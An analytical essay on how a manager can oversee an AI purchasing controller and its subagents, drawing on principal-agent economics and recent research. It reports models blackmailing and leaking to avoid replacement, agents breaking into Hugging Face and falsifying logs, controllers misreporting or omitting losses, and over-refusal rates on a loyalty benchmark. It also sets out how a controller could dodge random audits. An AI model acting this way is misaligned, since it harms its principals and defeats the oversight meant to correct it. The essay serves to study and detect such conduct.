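If only the result is rewarded, a controller early in training scores highest by working alone and never practises delegating. A bonus for starting subagents makes the pointless strategy score highest. Adding a reward for finished subtasks makes the sensible split score highest. But a controller could still hand out many trivial subtasks that are certain to finish. This would score 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.30, more than any of the three strategies. The Kimi Team gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training only the quality of the solution counts.

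They also limit how long the controller may take, using a measure called critical steps. For each stage of the work, it adds the controller's own steps to those of the slowest subagent:

CriticalSteps = Σₜ (S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t))

If the controller takes one step to start three subagents that need 4, 6 and 20 steps, the stage counts as 21. Splitting the longest job in half reduces this to 11. Starting ten more subagents with five steps each leaves the count at 11, so the controller neither gains nor loses by it, but the customer may have to pay for the extra computing. *E$^3$-Orch* (2026) describes another controller trained in this way, whose reward includes a penalty for cost and a term for whether the plans are well formed and executable. There too, the agents that carry out the work stay fixed.

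The training clearly made K2.5 a better controller. On broad searches it was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and its accuracy, measured by a score that penalises both missing and wrong items, rose from 72.8 to 79.0 per cent. But a better controller serves its principal only as well as the final term of the reward, r_perf, reflects what the principal wants. If the wholesaler trained a controller this way and used the on-time share as r_perf, the controller would become excellent at raising that share, whatever the cost. None of the three terms rewards the controller for telling the user which options it rejected.

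The Kimi Team's paper is about how to make delegation work and does not test whether the controller hides anything, but it is good evidence for the ordinary version of the problem. The developers wanted useful delegation and could measure the number of subagents, but that number did not reliably reflect how useful the delegation was, so they had to add another term.

### Other parties with claims on the agent

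A purchasing agent also talks to suppliers, who want it to pay more. Models learn to help whoever is talking to them, and a supplier can exploit this. Suppose the office-supplies agent is allowed to spend up to $4,300 on paper and the slower supplier asks for its limit. If the agent answers truthfully, the supplier can raise its price from $20.00 to $21.50 a carton, and the wholesaler pays $300 more for the same slow delivery.

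*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces a benchmark called PrincipalBench to measure this. In each of its 75 test cases, a principal gives the agent a task, some private facts and some limits. The agent then talks separately to a counterparty, played by another language model, which probes, flatters or applies pressure. In one case the agent is selling a used car for an owner who is asking $15,000 and would accept $12,000. The agent fails if it reveals the minimum, gives in to an ultimatum, or hints that the owner is in a hurry. It can also fail by drafting a listing that reveals the minimum, or by exposing a third person's confidential information. In some cases the principal makes only reasonable requests and the agent fails only if it refuses, so a model can't do well by refusing everything.

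Li and Shi tested 13 models on a core set of 36 cases. They ran each model on every case with three sets of instructions, one with no advice on loyalty, one with seven rules about it, and one with the same rules plus a label on each message showing who the reader was. They repeated the whole set five times. A program searched the transcripts for leaked facts, and language models judged whether the agent had failed its principal.

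Nine models failed in less than 20 per cent of runs. Three failed in more than half: GPT-5-mini in 53.6 per cent, GPT-5 in 71.1 per cent and Qwen3.5-27B in 75.3 per cent. GLM-4.6 was in between, at 46 per cent. The three worst models refused legitimate requests in 67 per cent of runs and leaked in 3 per cent, while the nine best refused in 14 per cent and leaked in 12 per cent. On cases written after Li and Shi had finished their training experiments, the leak rate of the nine best models rose to 18 per cent.

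The seven rules tell the agent to treat the counterparty as a stranger whose credentials and urgency prove nothing, and to refuse without listing what it is withholding. They helped some models and harmed others. In one run of the test, Qwen3-32B's failure rate fell from 25 to 12 per cent with the rules, but GPT-5-mini's rose from 44 to 76 per cent because it became even more suspicious.

Li and Shi argue that the trade-off between leaking and refusing is a structural limit. They tried further training, more data and different rewards on small models, and each time an improvement on one side made the other worse. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had trained the previous version partly on business skills and resistance to hostile agents, and found that this had contributed to dishonesty. Without that training, Opus 4.8 was more honest but also easier to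 scam and a worse negotiator. Training a purchasing agent to be tough may therefore also make it less honest. The case for a strict limit is weaker, because Mistral-Large failed in only 11 per cent of runs overall, compared with 19.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet, so any limit seems to vary between models.

The results have other limitations. Several of the models are more than a year old, and a human negotiator might find weaknesses that a scripted model misses. Li and Shi did not test the same models with only one party present, so the refusals may reflect general caution more than loyalty. Li also works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate for customers.

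PrincipalBench doesn't include a controller with agents below it, or two principals with equally valid claims. Both matter at the wholesaler. The finance department may want lower spending while the warehouse wants punctual deliveries, and if both can instruct the controller, the controller can't fully satisfy either. A local agent that a supplier has won over will pass the supplier's account up to the controller, which may then act on it without having spoken to the supplier.

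### Pressure and long runs

In 2025, Lynch and colleagues tested models for what Anthropic calls "agentic misalignment" by placing them in fictional dilemmas at work. Nobody told the models to protect themselves, but some were given information that they were about to be replaced, or instructions that conflicted with the company's plans. According to Rauba and colleagues, models from every developer tested sometimes behaved like malicious insiders when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. They blackmailed officials and leaked secrets to competitors.

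These results are now mainly of historical interest for Claude. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of cases, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in the same evaluation. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in the accompanying research article *Teaching Claude Why*, explain that Claude 4 was the first model family Anthropic checked for such behaviour during training. Anthropic then changed its safety training. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* quotes the company as believing that the behaviour originally came from internet texts that portray AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. If that is right, a controller can pick up a goal from texts about AI even when its instructions and training score are sound.

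A perfect score on the famous blackmail test is encouraging, but it's weaker evidence about behaviour the test doesn't cover. A follow-up study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog examined a wide range of simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human proxy. The study was designed to find failures, so its examples don't show how common they are. But they are closer to the wholesaler's situation than blackmail is, because a controller can change what the manager learns about the week by altering a delivery record, without threatening anyone.

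A difficult task can also create this pressure, even when nothing threatens the agent. In 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the intrusion was driven mainly by an internal research model that used misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A purchasing controller might face similar pressure if it had to meet a target of 98 per cent punctuality in a week when a port was closed.

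An agent's behaviour can also change during a run, without further training. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent would continue something harmful that it would not start. In each of 20 scenarios, an agent received half-finished work and was told to continue it. A modified model had written the earlier part, which included a plan to do something prohibited and an action about to be carried out. Protected records showed whether the new agent carried out the prohibited action or only talked about it.

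Across the four set-ups the researchers tested, agents did harm in 0 to 5 per cent of normal tasks and in 40 to 95 per cent of tasks where they inherited the unsafe work. They did harm less often, by 5 to 45 percentage points, when the researchers asked directly for the same harmful result. The researchers planted the unsafe work themselves, so the experiment does not show how often unsafe plans arise naturally.

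A long-running controller regularly picks up earlier work, mostly its own, from condensed summaries. If it told its agents on Tuesday to skip slow suppliers because of a strike, the summary may record only "we use suppliers that deliver at least 95 per cent on time". By Friday the strike is over, but the rule looks like settled policy. The same could happen with a rule that a local agent made up and the controller adopted from the agent's report. In both cases the controller acquires a new goal that nobody gave it.

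### Covert goals as hidden action or hidden type

Researchers say an AI system is "scheming" when it covertly pursues goals its principal does not share. Rauba and colleagues define scheming as deliberately withholding, distorting or shaping information for such a goal. They argue that economists already understand this behavior. Scheming is an agent's best response to imperfect monitoring when its goal conflicts with the principal's, it knows things the principal does not, and it is aware of when and how people are watching.

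An agent takes a hidden action when it secretly works against its principal now. It conceals its type when it behaves well for now to gain trust and autonomy that it can use later. AI researchers have called these "covert subversion" and "deferred subversion", but Rauba and colleagues consider the new names unnecessary. Translating them into the older terms is useful because each problem has its own remedies. Better monitoring and rewards for good outcomes help against hidden action, while hidden type calls for screening, meaning tests that good and bad agents would respond to differently.

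Whether these remedies transfer depends partly on whether a model maximises anything stable. Rauba and colleagues reply that developers train models to optimise an objective, but this shows only that training favoured behaviour that scored well. A model can learn such behaviour without acquiring a high score as its goal. Gabison and Xian point out that developers don't generally build rationality into these agents, whose behaviour can change when someone rewords an instruction or adds distracting information. Wu and colleagues' results on inherited work also cast doubt on a stable goal. An agent that almost never does harm from a clean start, but often does when it takes over a bad plan, is hard to classify as either a good type or a bad one.

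The idea of hidden action holds up fairly well against this objection, since the manager loses the same $255 either way, but the idea of hidden type holds up less well. One can keep it by defining an agent's type as everything it would do in every situation, but then a week's trial reveals only a tiny part of that type. If scheming is a rational response, an agent should scheme less when detection becomes more likely, whereas one that schemes out of bad habit should carry on as before.

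The other difficulty is what a contract with a model would be. Rauba and colleagues leave the full answer open, and treating deployment as the signing provides a date but no terms. In the theory they use, a principal influences an agent with two tools. She can restrict which outcomes are possible, and she can attach payments to them. An agent of type θ that faces outcome x and payment m receives

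v = u(x, θ) + m

The gold miner digs harder because m rises by $100 when he finds something and he wants the money. Offering the purchasing controller $100 has no effect unless its training or instructions have made it act as if $100 mattered. Unlike the miner, a model also can't refuse a bad contract. So most of what corresponds to payment takes place during training, before the wholesaler buys the system. After deployment, the manager is left mainly with x, the outcomes she allows, which she controls through permissions and approvals.

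Rauba and colleagues conclude that custom rewards in reinforcement learning can't be the whole solution, because they have not stopped models from developing goals such as self-preservation. But Anthropic later reported that changes in training had apparently stopped its models from blackmailing in its evaluation, though other failures remain. Training therefore seems more effective than Rauba and colleagues allowed, but the developer controls it, and the wholesaler can't use it to correct a controller during daily operations.

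Rauba and colleagues write mainly about local agents, but much of their argument also applies when the supervisor's goals diverge. The exception is their assumption that someone with the right goals designs the remedies. They allow the designer of the rules to be either the person who builds the system or the higher-level agent. If a higher-level agent that wants punctuality above all else designs the rules, economic tools such as screening and monitoring will work well but serve the wrong goal. By the paper's own measure, they would reduce the loss from delegation between the controller and its agents, while the manager's loss rose.

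### Error, misunderstanding or a different goal

The manager who discovers the $21.50 paper doesn't yet know whether the controller's goals differ from hers. The controller may have made an error, such as misreading a price. It may have misunderstood her, perhaps taking "punctual delivery matters" to mean that nothing else does. Or it may have a different, persistent goal that it would keep pursuing even if it knew exactly what she wanted. She can't tell which from a single order, because all three would produce the same invoice.

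The principal can learn the most by correcting the misunderstanding and seeing what happens. Under Li and Shi's seven rules, for example, agents often refused the principal's own requests, such as helping her draft a self-review. This looked like disloyalty, but the agents had mistaken her for the counterparty. In a separate set of 12 such cases, the agents refused in nine. Adding a one-line label showing who was speaking cut this to three, so most of the problem was a lack of information.

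At the wholesaler, the manager might tell the controller that a late load of paper costs $500 and that it should minimise the expected total cost. Suppose she initially gives misunderstanding a 60 per cent chance of explaining the overpaying, error 30 per cent and a different goal 10 per cent. She also estimates how likely the overpaying is to continue under each explanation. If it continues, and nearly all of the extra money still goes on speed, her beliefs should change as follows.

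| Explanation | Before the correction | Chance that overpaying continues | After it continues | After the extra money still buys speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 30% | 0.30 | 43% | 8% |
| Misunderstanding | 60% | 0.05 | 14% | 23% |
| Different goal | 10% | 0.90 | 43% | 69% |

The last column assumes that a pattern this one-sided would appear only one time in ten if error were the cause, compared with nine in ten under either of the other two explanations. All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the failed correction first counts against misunderstanding, and the direction of the remaining mistakes then counts against error.

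If the controller stops overpaying after she corrects it, that may be only weak evidence that it shares her goal. If she starts with a 10 per cent probability that its goal is different, and a controller with a different goal would keep overpaying nine times in ten, its stopping reduces that probability to about 1 per cent. But such a controller may stop only while it knows she is watching. If it would do that nine times in ten, the probability stays at about 10 per cent, and she has learned almost nothing about its goals. To learn more, she would need to compare orders it expects her to check with orders it doesn't.

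She also needs to test whether the preference for speed persists. If it disappears when she rewords the instruction or restarts the controller with a fresh context, it probably came from the wording or something in the history. If it survives both changes and shows up for packaging and cleaning supplies as well as paper, a lasting disposition is more likely, but the tests wouldn't show where that disposition came from. GPT-5 refused its principal's requests under all three sets of instructions in PrincipalBench, but this looks more like excessive caution from training than a plan to serve someone else.

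Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest another kind of evidence, borrowed from the economics of costly signals. A controller whose goals match the manager's loses little when she makes a decision in its place, whereas one with different goals loses more, so a willingness to ask her could be a sign of alignment. They recognise that counting the questions wouldn't work, because a clever controller could ask only about orders where it doesn't mind the answer. If it consults her 50 times a week about pens but never about whether to choose a fast supplier or a cheap one, she learns more from which questions it asks than from how many.

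## Whether an aligned controller is enough

People who work on AI alignment disagree about how much it would settle if the manager could establish that her controller has exactly the same goals as she does. On one view, it would settle the main question, because an aligned controller would pick good local agents, check their work and correct them. On the other view, goals exist at several levels, and a group of agents can produce results that none of them, including the controller, was aiming for.

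### Goals at several levels

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit sets out the second view in an edited conversation with Claude. A company consists of departments, which consist of people, and it often makes sense to treat all of them as agents. Kulveit calls the whole a "superagent" and its parts "subagents". He counts a group as an agent if attributing beliefs and goals to it helps to predict what it does, a test he borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A corporation usually passes this test, while a random crowd does not.

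In the purchasing system, the superagent would be the whole formed by the controller and its 20 local agents, so the controller is itself a subagent in Kulveit's sense.

Kulveit argues that AI alignment lacks a good mathematical theory of agents made up of other agents. He compares this to the study of conflict before game theory, when military strategists and gamblers each understood part of it and few people expected mathematics to help. He wants a theory that represents the parts and the whole as the same type of object, so that it works at any scale. A model in which agents vote and the result is a contract fails this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. The objects must also represent intentions, and the theory must be rich enough to describe real situations, including conflicts between levels, a whole that gains agency at the expense of its parts, and goals that one level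 has about another, such as a company's wish for more loyal employees.

Williamson's formula for control loss includes only the principal's goals. The principal-agent model gives every party a goal, but it doesn't show when 21 parties together amount to another agent. Kulveit considers two alternatives. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian Frames represent actions better than beliefs or goals. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, appeals to him because it expresses nearly everything as beliefs and lets predictions and control run in both directions between levels. He doesn't offer a finished theory of his own.

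In the comments, a reader suggested that the key question was still whether the agents at the top are aligned. The reader also worried that alignment researchers rely too much on mathematics, since economists and psychologists understand complex systems by combining many partial tools. Kulveit answered that being a superagent has nothing to do with being powerful, and gave the example of a university's Tea Appreciation Society, a weak superagent made up of its members. He also argued that a mathematical specification of how an AI system's values should change would hold up better than a verbal one as systems become more intelligent. The reader still thought that treating a single mind as several agents is not very useful, and expected this to be true of the first very capable AI systems too.

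The dispute about minds matters little here, because the local agents are separate programs with their own instructions. Kulveit's reply about power clarifies his terms, but it doesn't answer the objection for a purchasing hierarchy, where the controller does have power over the other agents. Answering it would require showing that a hierarchy can go wrong even when its controller is aligned.

### A faithful controller and an overfull warehouse

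Suppose the controller has the same goal as the manager, the lowest total cost, and tells each local agent to buy at the lowest price per unit. In a normal week, each of the 20 agents buys 40 pallets. The warehouse has room for 1,000 pallets, so the usual 800 fit. One week, suppliers in every product group offer $20 off each pallet to customers who buy at least 60.

Every agent accepts, buys 60 pallets and saves $1,200. The extra goods will sell eventually, so each decision looks sensible. But together the agents buy 1,200 pallets, and the wholesaler has to rent space for 200 of them at $150 each. The rent comes to $30,000 and the discounts to $24,000, so the wholesaler is $6,000 worse off than if every agent had ignored the offer. If only ten agents had accepted, the warehouse would have been exactly full and the wholesaler would have saved $12,000, but each agent beyond the tenth saved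 $1,200 and added $3,000 in rent.

Economists call such a cost an externality because it falls on someone other than the decision-maker. Nobody lied or disobeyed, and the controller had no goal of its own. It may not have foreseen the problem, since its agents' short reports may leave out the number of pallets.

Even after the controller knows the quantities, it has to find the right remedy. If it charged each agent $150 for every extra pallet, accepting the offer would cost an agent $3,000, all 20 would decline, and the wholesaler would lose the possible $12,000 saving. The controller does better to let ten agents accept and tell the others to wait. Choosing this remedy requires someone who knows all 20 plans and cares about the total cost, which is a good reason to have a central controller and to want it aligned.

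The example shows that locally reasonable goals can conflict under an aligned controller, but ordinary economics explains the conflict without a theory of superagents. The group is barely an agent by Kulveit's own test. Saying that it "wants" a full warehouse predicts its behaviour badly, because it stops filling the warehouse as soon as the discount ends.

A better candidate for a goal that belongs to no single agent would be a preference for fast suppliers that persists after the manager has replaced the hierarchy's controller. The preference could survive in the local agents' standing instructions, the list of approved suppliers and the summaries of earlier weeks. A new controller that shares the manager's goal might then mistake the old punctuality rule for her policy. In that case it would be useful to attribute the goal to the system as a whole, and replacing the controller would not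 be enough to remove it.

### Faithful agents under a biased controller

In the opposite case, the local agents obey the controller's 95 per cent punctuality rule, find the lowest price among the suppliers it allows and report it truthfully. The wholesaler still loses $25,500 a week on average, and replacing all 20 agents with more capable ones would not reduce the loss. The loss would end if a controller that shared the manager's goal withdrew the rule.

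A biased controller also makes the first problem worse. It has no incentive to limit the discounts, because storage costs don't affect its score and a full warehouse may even reduce urgent orders. If both problems occurred in the same week, the wholesaler would lose $31,500. An aligned controller would at least aim to prevent both losses, but it would still have to catch the errors of the agents below it. Researchers have tested how well central agents do this by deliberately adding errors.

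### When a central agent catches errors

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared three ways of organizing agents on programming, arithmetic, translation and text evaluation. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat group, all the agents talk to each other, and in a hierarchy, a higher agent receives the work of others. The researchers used two existing systems of each kind and, without the other agents knowing, made one agent in each faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages.

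Hierarchies lost the least, 5.5 points on a 100-point scale, while flat groups lost 10.5 and chains lost 23.7. The exact size of the advantage is uncertain because the paper's conclusion gives larger losses for hierarchies, 12.1 and 9.2 per cent for the two methods. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are long out of date.

Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage to a higher agent that receives several answers to the same sub-task. In one of the hierarchical systems, for example, two agents debate and a third judges. The wholesaler's hierarchy lacks this protection because only one agent buys paper. The controller can't compare that agent's quotes with anyone else's unless it has a second agent repeat the work.

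A newer and larger study also favours central checking, though less clearly than its best-known figures suggest. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and structure, with models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their six benchmarks included financial analysis, web research and software repair. They estimated that, compared with a single agent, errors grew by a factor of 17.2 for agents that worked independently, 7.8 for agents that debated as equals and 4.4 for agents under a central orchestrator.

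These factors measure the extra work caused by failures of coordination, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the text the agents produced. A factor of 17 therefore doesn't mean that the independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Groups of agents failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. After allowing for other features of coordination, the researchers found that the larger factors had no significant overall effect on performance. The independent agents were also a weak baseline, since the program that combined their answers joined them together without checking them.

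Central agents did catch some kinds of error. With a central agent in place, agents left out information established earlier in 8.3 per cent of cases, down from between 15.8 and 25.2 per cent at baseline. But centralised systems completed about the same share of tasks as single agents (46.3 per cent against 46.6 per cent) and took nearly four times as many turns. They did far better in financial analysis, where agents could study separate questions, and far worse in a planning game where each step depended on the last. Buying for 20 product groups is more like the financial work, at least until the groups compete for warehouse space.

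In a smaller test on web research, Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models. For all three model developers, teams with strong local agents and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with weak local agents and a strong orchestrator. It may therefore be a mistake to spend the whole budget on an excellent controller and save on the agents below it. However, this result concerns ability, and a strong local agent still can't correct a controller's goal.

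### When a central agent passes errors on

A hierarchy does much worse when the controller is the only route for information. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed or altered messages between agents but left the agents themselves unchanged. They used 100 tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models, and successfully applied nearly 16,000 faults. Their hierarchy had a supervisor and one worker. Their "flat" system was a chain with an extra link that took the worker's evidence straight to the agent making the final decision. The three structures ranked quite differently than in the older study.

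| Structure | Loss of score with one faulty agent (Huang and colleagues) | Tasks completed despite faulty messages (Zhou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | 5.5 points | 3.2% |
| Flat | 10.5 points | 53.0% |
| Chain | 23.7 points | 3.3% |

The two studies don't contradict each other. In each, the best structure gave the deciding agent another source to fall back on, either a second answer or a second copy of the evidence. The extra link in Zhou and colleagues' system raised success by about 66 percentage points when the message carrying the evidence got lost, but by less than one point when the fault occurred before the two routes separated. Switching models rescued at most 4.5 per cent of failed runs, while switching to the structure with the extra link rescued 19 to 27 per cent.

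Asking again helps only if the new answer avoids the original fault. In one test, the researchers had the system reject damaged evidence and fetch it again. This fixed all 18 runs of a chain when the fault affected only the first delivery, but none when it also affected the new deliveries. The wholesaler's controller would have the same problem if it asked the office-supplies agent to confirm its own mistaken report. Incomplete messages were especially hard to notice, and 76.2 per cent of the failures they caused gave no immediate sign.

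*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread of errors much like an infection. Let s(t) list how likely each agent is to hold an error at step t, and let the matrix A record which agents are connected. While few agents hold the error,

s(t + 1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t)

where I is the identity matrix, β is how readily an error passes along a connection and δ is how readily an agent drops it. The error spreads if βρ(A) > δ, where ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of A. For a controller connected to 20 agents, ρ(A) is √20, or about 4.5, while for 21 agents in a chain it is just under 2. If δ is 0.2, an error spreads through the hierarchy once β exceeds about 0.045 and through the chain once β exceeds about 0.10. When the researchers fitted their model to experiments, it reproduced the rapid spread they had observed through central agents and the slower spread in decentralised groups.

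The formula treats the controller as just another agent with many connections. A controller that checks every report before using it would lower β, so it could stop errors that a careless one would send to all 20 agents.

An error does much more damage when it reaches every agent than when it reaches only one. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave groups of Qwen models false information while they answered questions that required several documents. Across six structures, including a hierarchy, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average when every agent received the same error, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one did. The false information came with the shared task, not from a controller. But a controller's mistaken rule also reaches every agent at once, and agents that all received the same rule cannot easily correct one another.

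Yu and colleagues also offer part of a theory that links the levels. They measure how strongly each agent's output changes when its input contains an error, then multiply these effects along each path and add up the paths. If a local agent carries half of an error into its report and the controller carries 40 per cent of that into its summary, the path carries 20 per cent of the original error. These predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the structure. The method is useful for finding weak points, but it would not satisfy Kulveit because it describes only errors and does not cover goals.

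Some errors start with the central agent. Huang and colleagues found that two systems solved fewer programming problems when the agent that hands out tasks was faulty (25.3 and 22.0 per cent) than when the agent that writes the code was faulty (29.3 and 26.8 per cent). *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) attributes 84.7, 52.6 and 100 per cent of the errors in three research systems' final reports to the orchestrator. In the first two systems the orchestrator was among the most accurate agents. It presumably accounts for so many of the errors because it writes the final text and no other agent corrects it. Most of its errors in those two systems concerned citations, so they don't suggest that it was trying to mislead anyone.

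A controller may also notice a problem without solving it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines failed runs of Magentic-One, a Microsoft system whose orchestrator keeps a record of progress. In 41 per cent of these runs, the system detected a problem but did not respond effectively. Most of these detections came from the orchestrator noticing that the agents were stuck in a loop. In 90 per cent of the runs, the system failed to use available evidence against the error. Since the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often the orchestrator prevented one.

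The quality of the local agents therefore still matters under a good controller. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) found that the error rates of two commercial systems were within 1.1 and 7.8 percentage points of their weaker local agents' error rates.

### What an aligned controller secures

An agent that gives orders worked against its principal in only one of these tests, where Huang and colleagues rewrote its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes. The other tests show how well a well-meaning controller copes with faults, which depends on what information reaches the controller and whether it uses that information. The case for aligning the central controller first therefore rests mainly on the second purchasing example, where better local agents would not have reduced the loss.

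An aligned controller intends to serve the manager and is willing to change its instructions when they turn out badly, but it may lack the information or skill to do so. The controller in the warehouse example would have limited the discounts if it had known the number of pallets in time. The manager can help by requiring quantities in every report and by giving the controller the warehouse's own figures to check them against. Without these measures, even a loyal controller would not have saved the $6,000.

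Another question is whom the controller should be aligned with. Kulveit calls a version of this the "self-unalignment problem", in which an AI system tries to serve a person whose own goals conflict. The wholesaler's departments could similarly disagree about the discounts. Finance may want ten discounts and a full warehouse, while the warehouse staff may want none because they work faster with empty aisles. Someone at the wholesaler has to decide how to weigh the discounts against the empty aisles.

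## How to find out that a controller has diverged

The manager can't learn from the Friday summary whether her controller shares her goals, because the controller wrote it, and a longer summary would have the same problem. She needs evidence the controller didn't write. She or the developer can also examine the controller itself by testing it, reading its reasoning or looking at its internal calculations.

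### Records from outside the controller

The fullest evidence is a log in which ordinary software records every message, quote and order as it happens. A log would show the manager both paper quotes, the controller's answer to the office-supplies agent, and any instruction such as the 95 per cent punctuality rule. But it can't include a quote that nobody requested, and it is much too long for her to read.

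A log is also useful only if the agents can't tamper with it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the break-in with Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The false entries it identified were all small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says in its own technical report that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI means that the logs accurately recorded false results.

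A direct report reaches the principal without passing through the controller. For each order, the local agent could file the price paid, the lowest quote it received, the number of quotes, and any supplier the controller had ruled out. These items leave out far more than a written summary does, but the manager chose them. A program can add them up, so she only has to read the totals. If 100 orders in a week resembled the printer-paper order, she would learn that the wholesaler had paid $30,000 more than the lowest quotes.

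Direct reports contain only what the local agents see and choose to disclose. Guo and colleagues' agents often failed to report their own failures, and agents reporting to the manager might do the same. The controller can also limit what the agents see. If its 95 per cent rule stopped the office-supplies agent from contacting the cheaper supplier, the agent's lowest quote would be $21.50 and it would report no overpayment. The manager should set the report format in software, because a controller that writes the agents' instructions could otherwise tell them what to report.

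| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log | Instructions, rejected quotes, approvals | Quotes nobody requested, reasons, contacts outside the logged channels |
| Direct reports | Overpayment against the lowest quote, excluded suppliers | Whatever the local agents didn't see or don't admit |
| Warehouse, supplier and bank records | What arrived, when, and at what price | The alternatives |

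### Comparing the accounts

The manager should compare the controller's list of orders with the warehouse's deliveries in both directions. If she starts from the list and looks for each delivery, she can find orders the controller invented. To find orders it left out, she has to start from the deliveries and look for each one on the list. METR used the second method to check whether OpenAI had given it enough transcripts. It picked 100 random messages the agents had sent one another and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages, although many transcripts lacked small parts.

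Contradictions are the easiest problem to spot. If the controller reports that 98 per cent of orders arrived on time and the warehouse recorded only 940 of 1,000 deliveries as on time, the summary is wrong, whatever the reason. The printer-paper summary would pass this check because everything in it is true, but comparing it with the direct reports would reveal that it omits $30,000 of overpayment. A one-sided pattern of omissions over many weeks would be stronger evidence than a single omission.

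None of these records would contain prices from suppliers that nobody asked for a quote, so the manager has to collect those separately. For 20 orders a week, she could have a clerk request quotes from suppliers that the controller never contacts. At five minutes per order, this would take an hour and 40 minutes. If these suppliers were often cheaper, even after she allowed for lateness, she would know that the controller's rule was costing her money.

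### Random audits

An audit checks a few orders thoroughly. Call an order diverted if the controller placed it to serve its own goal at the manager's expense. Suppose the controller diverted 10 of the week's 1,000 orders and the manager checks 100 at random. The first diverted order escapes her sample with probability 900/1,000, the next with probability 899/999, and so on. The chance that she misses all ten is

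(900/1,000) × (899/999) × … × (891/991) ≈ 0.35

so she finds at least one with a probability of about 65 per cent. To reach 95 per cent she would need to check about 260 orders, which at three minutes each takes 13 hours. The result depends heavily on how common diversion is.

| Diverted orders out of 1,000 | Chance that 100 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
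| 1 | 10% | 950 |
| 10 | 65% | 258 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 29 |

The loss of $25,500 a week came from about 100 orders, so an hour and a half of random checks would very probably uncover it. A single diverted order is almost impossible to find this way, which matters if one order can ruin the company. Checking for several weeks makes moderately rare diversions easier to find. If each week the controller diverts ten orders and the manager checks 100, the chance that she has found none after three weeks is only about 4 per cent, but by then the controller has diverted 30 orders.

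A clean audit doesn't prove that the controller diverted nothing. If it had diverted 28 orders, a sample of 100 would miss all of them about one time in 20. The calculation also assumes that the manager recognises a diverted order when she checks it. If she recognises only half, her chance of catching any of the ten falls from 65 to about 40 per cent. Each check therefore has to include the rejected quotes, and ideally a price from a supplier the controller didn't ask.

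The controller must not choose the sample. If it did, it could pick 100 of the 990 honest orders, and the chance of detection would fall from 65 per cent to zero. It could get the same result by learning beforehand which orders she would check, or by leaving the ten diverted orders off the list she draws from. She should therefore draw the sample after the week has ended, from the bank's list of payments. If she always checks the largest orders, she should also check some small ones at random, because otherwise the controller can safely divert small orders.

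A selection of transcripts can mislead even when nobody means it to. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. METR noted the limits of this collection, and OpenAI later supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board. During the visit when they received it, the investigators learned that a term they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name, which usually referred to one of the main coordinators.

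### Whether the threat of an audit deters

Audits may also prevent diversion. Let g be what the controller gains from an undetected diversion, L what it loses if the manager catches it, and p the chance that she does. Diverting an order pays on average if (1 − p)g is greater than pL. It stops paying once

p ≥ g/(g + L)

Picking the faster paper supplier raises the controller's score by 0.99 − 0.90 = 0.09 of an on-time delivery. Suppose the wholesaler cancels this gain whenever an audit finds a diverted order and also deducts one on-time delivery. Then L is 1, and p must be at least 0.09/1.09, or about 8.3 per cent, so checking 100 of the 1,000 orders would be enough. If the wholesaler deducted half a delivery, it would need to catch about 15 per cent of diverted orders, and if it only cancelled the gain, it would need to catch all of them.

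The penalty has to be larger if the manager's checks miss some diversions. If she checks 100 orders but recognises only half of the diversions, p is 0.05 and the deduction has to rise to at least 1.71 deliveries. However, a heavy penalty does harm when she mistakes a good decision for a diversion. The faster supplier is sometimes the right choice, and a controller that expects a penalty for every expensive choice may start using cheaper suppliers even for orders that need the faster one.

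The condition also assumes that L influences the controller's choices. A deduction, like any payment, influences a model only if training or instructions have made the model respond to it. A controller with fixed weights also does not learn from a penalty unless someone adds the result to its context. The manager can threaten to replace the controller, but she cannot measure how much that threat influences it, if at all.

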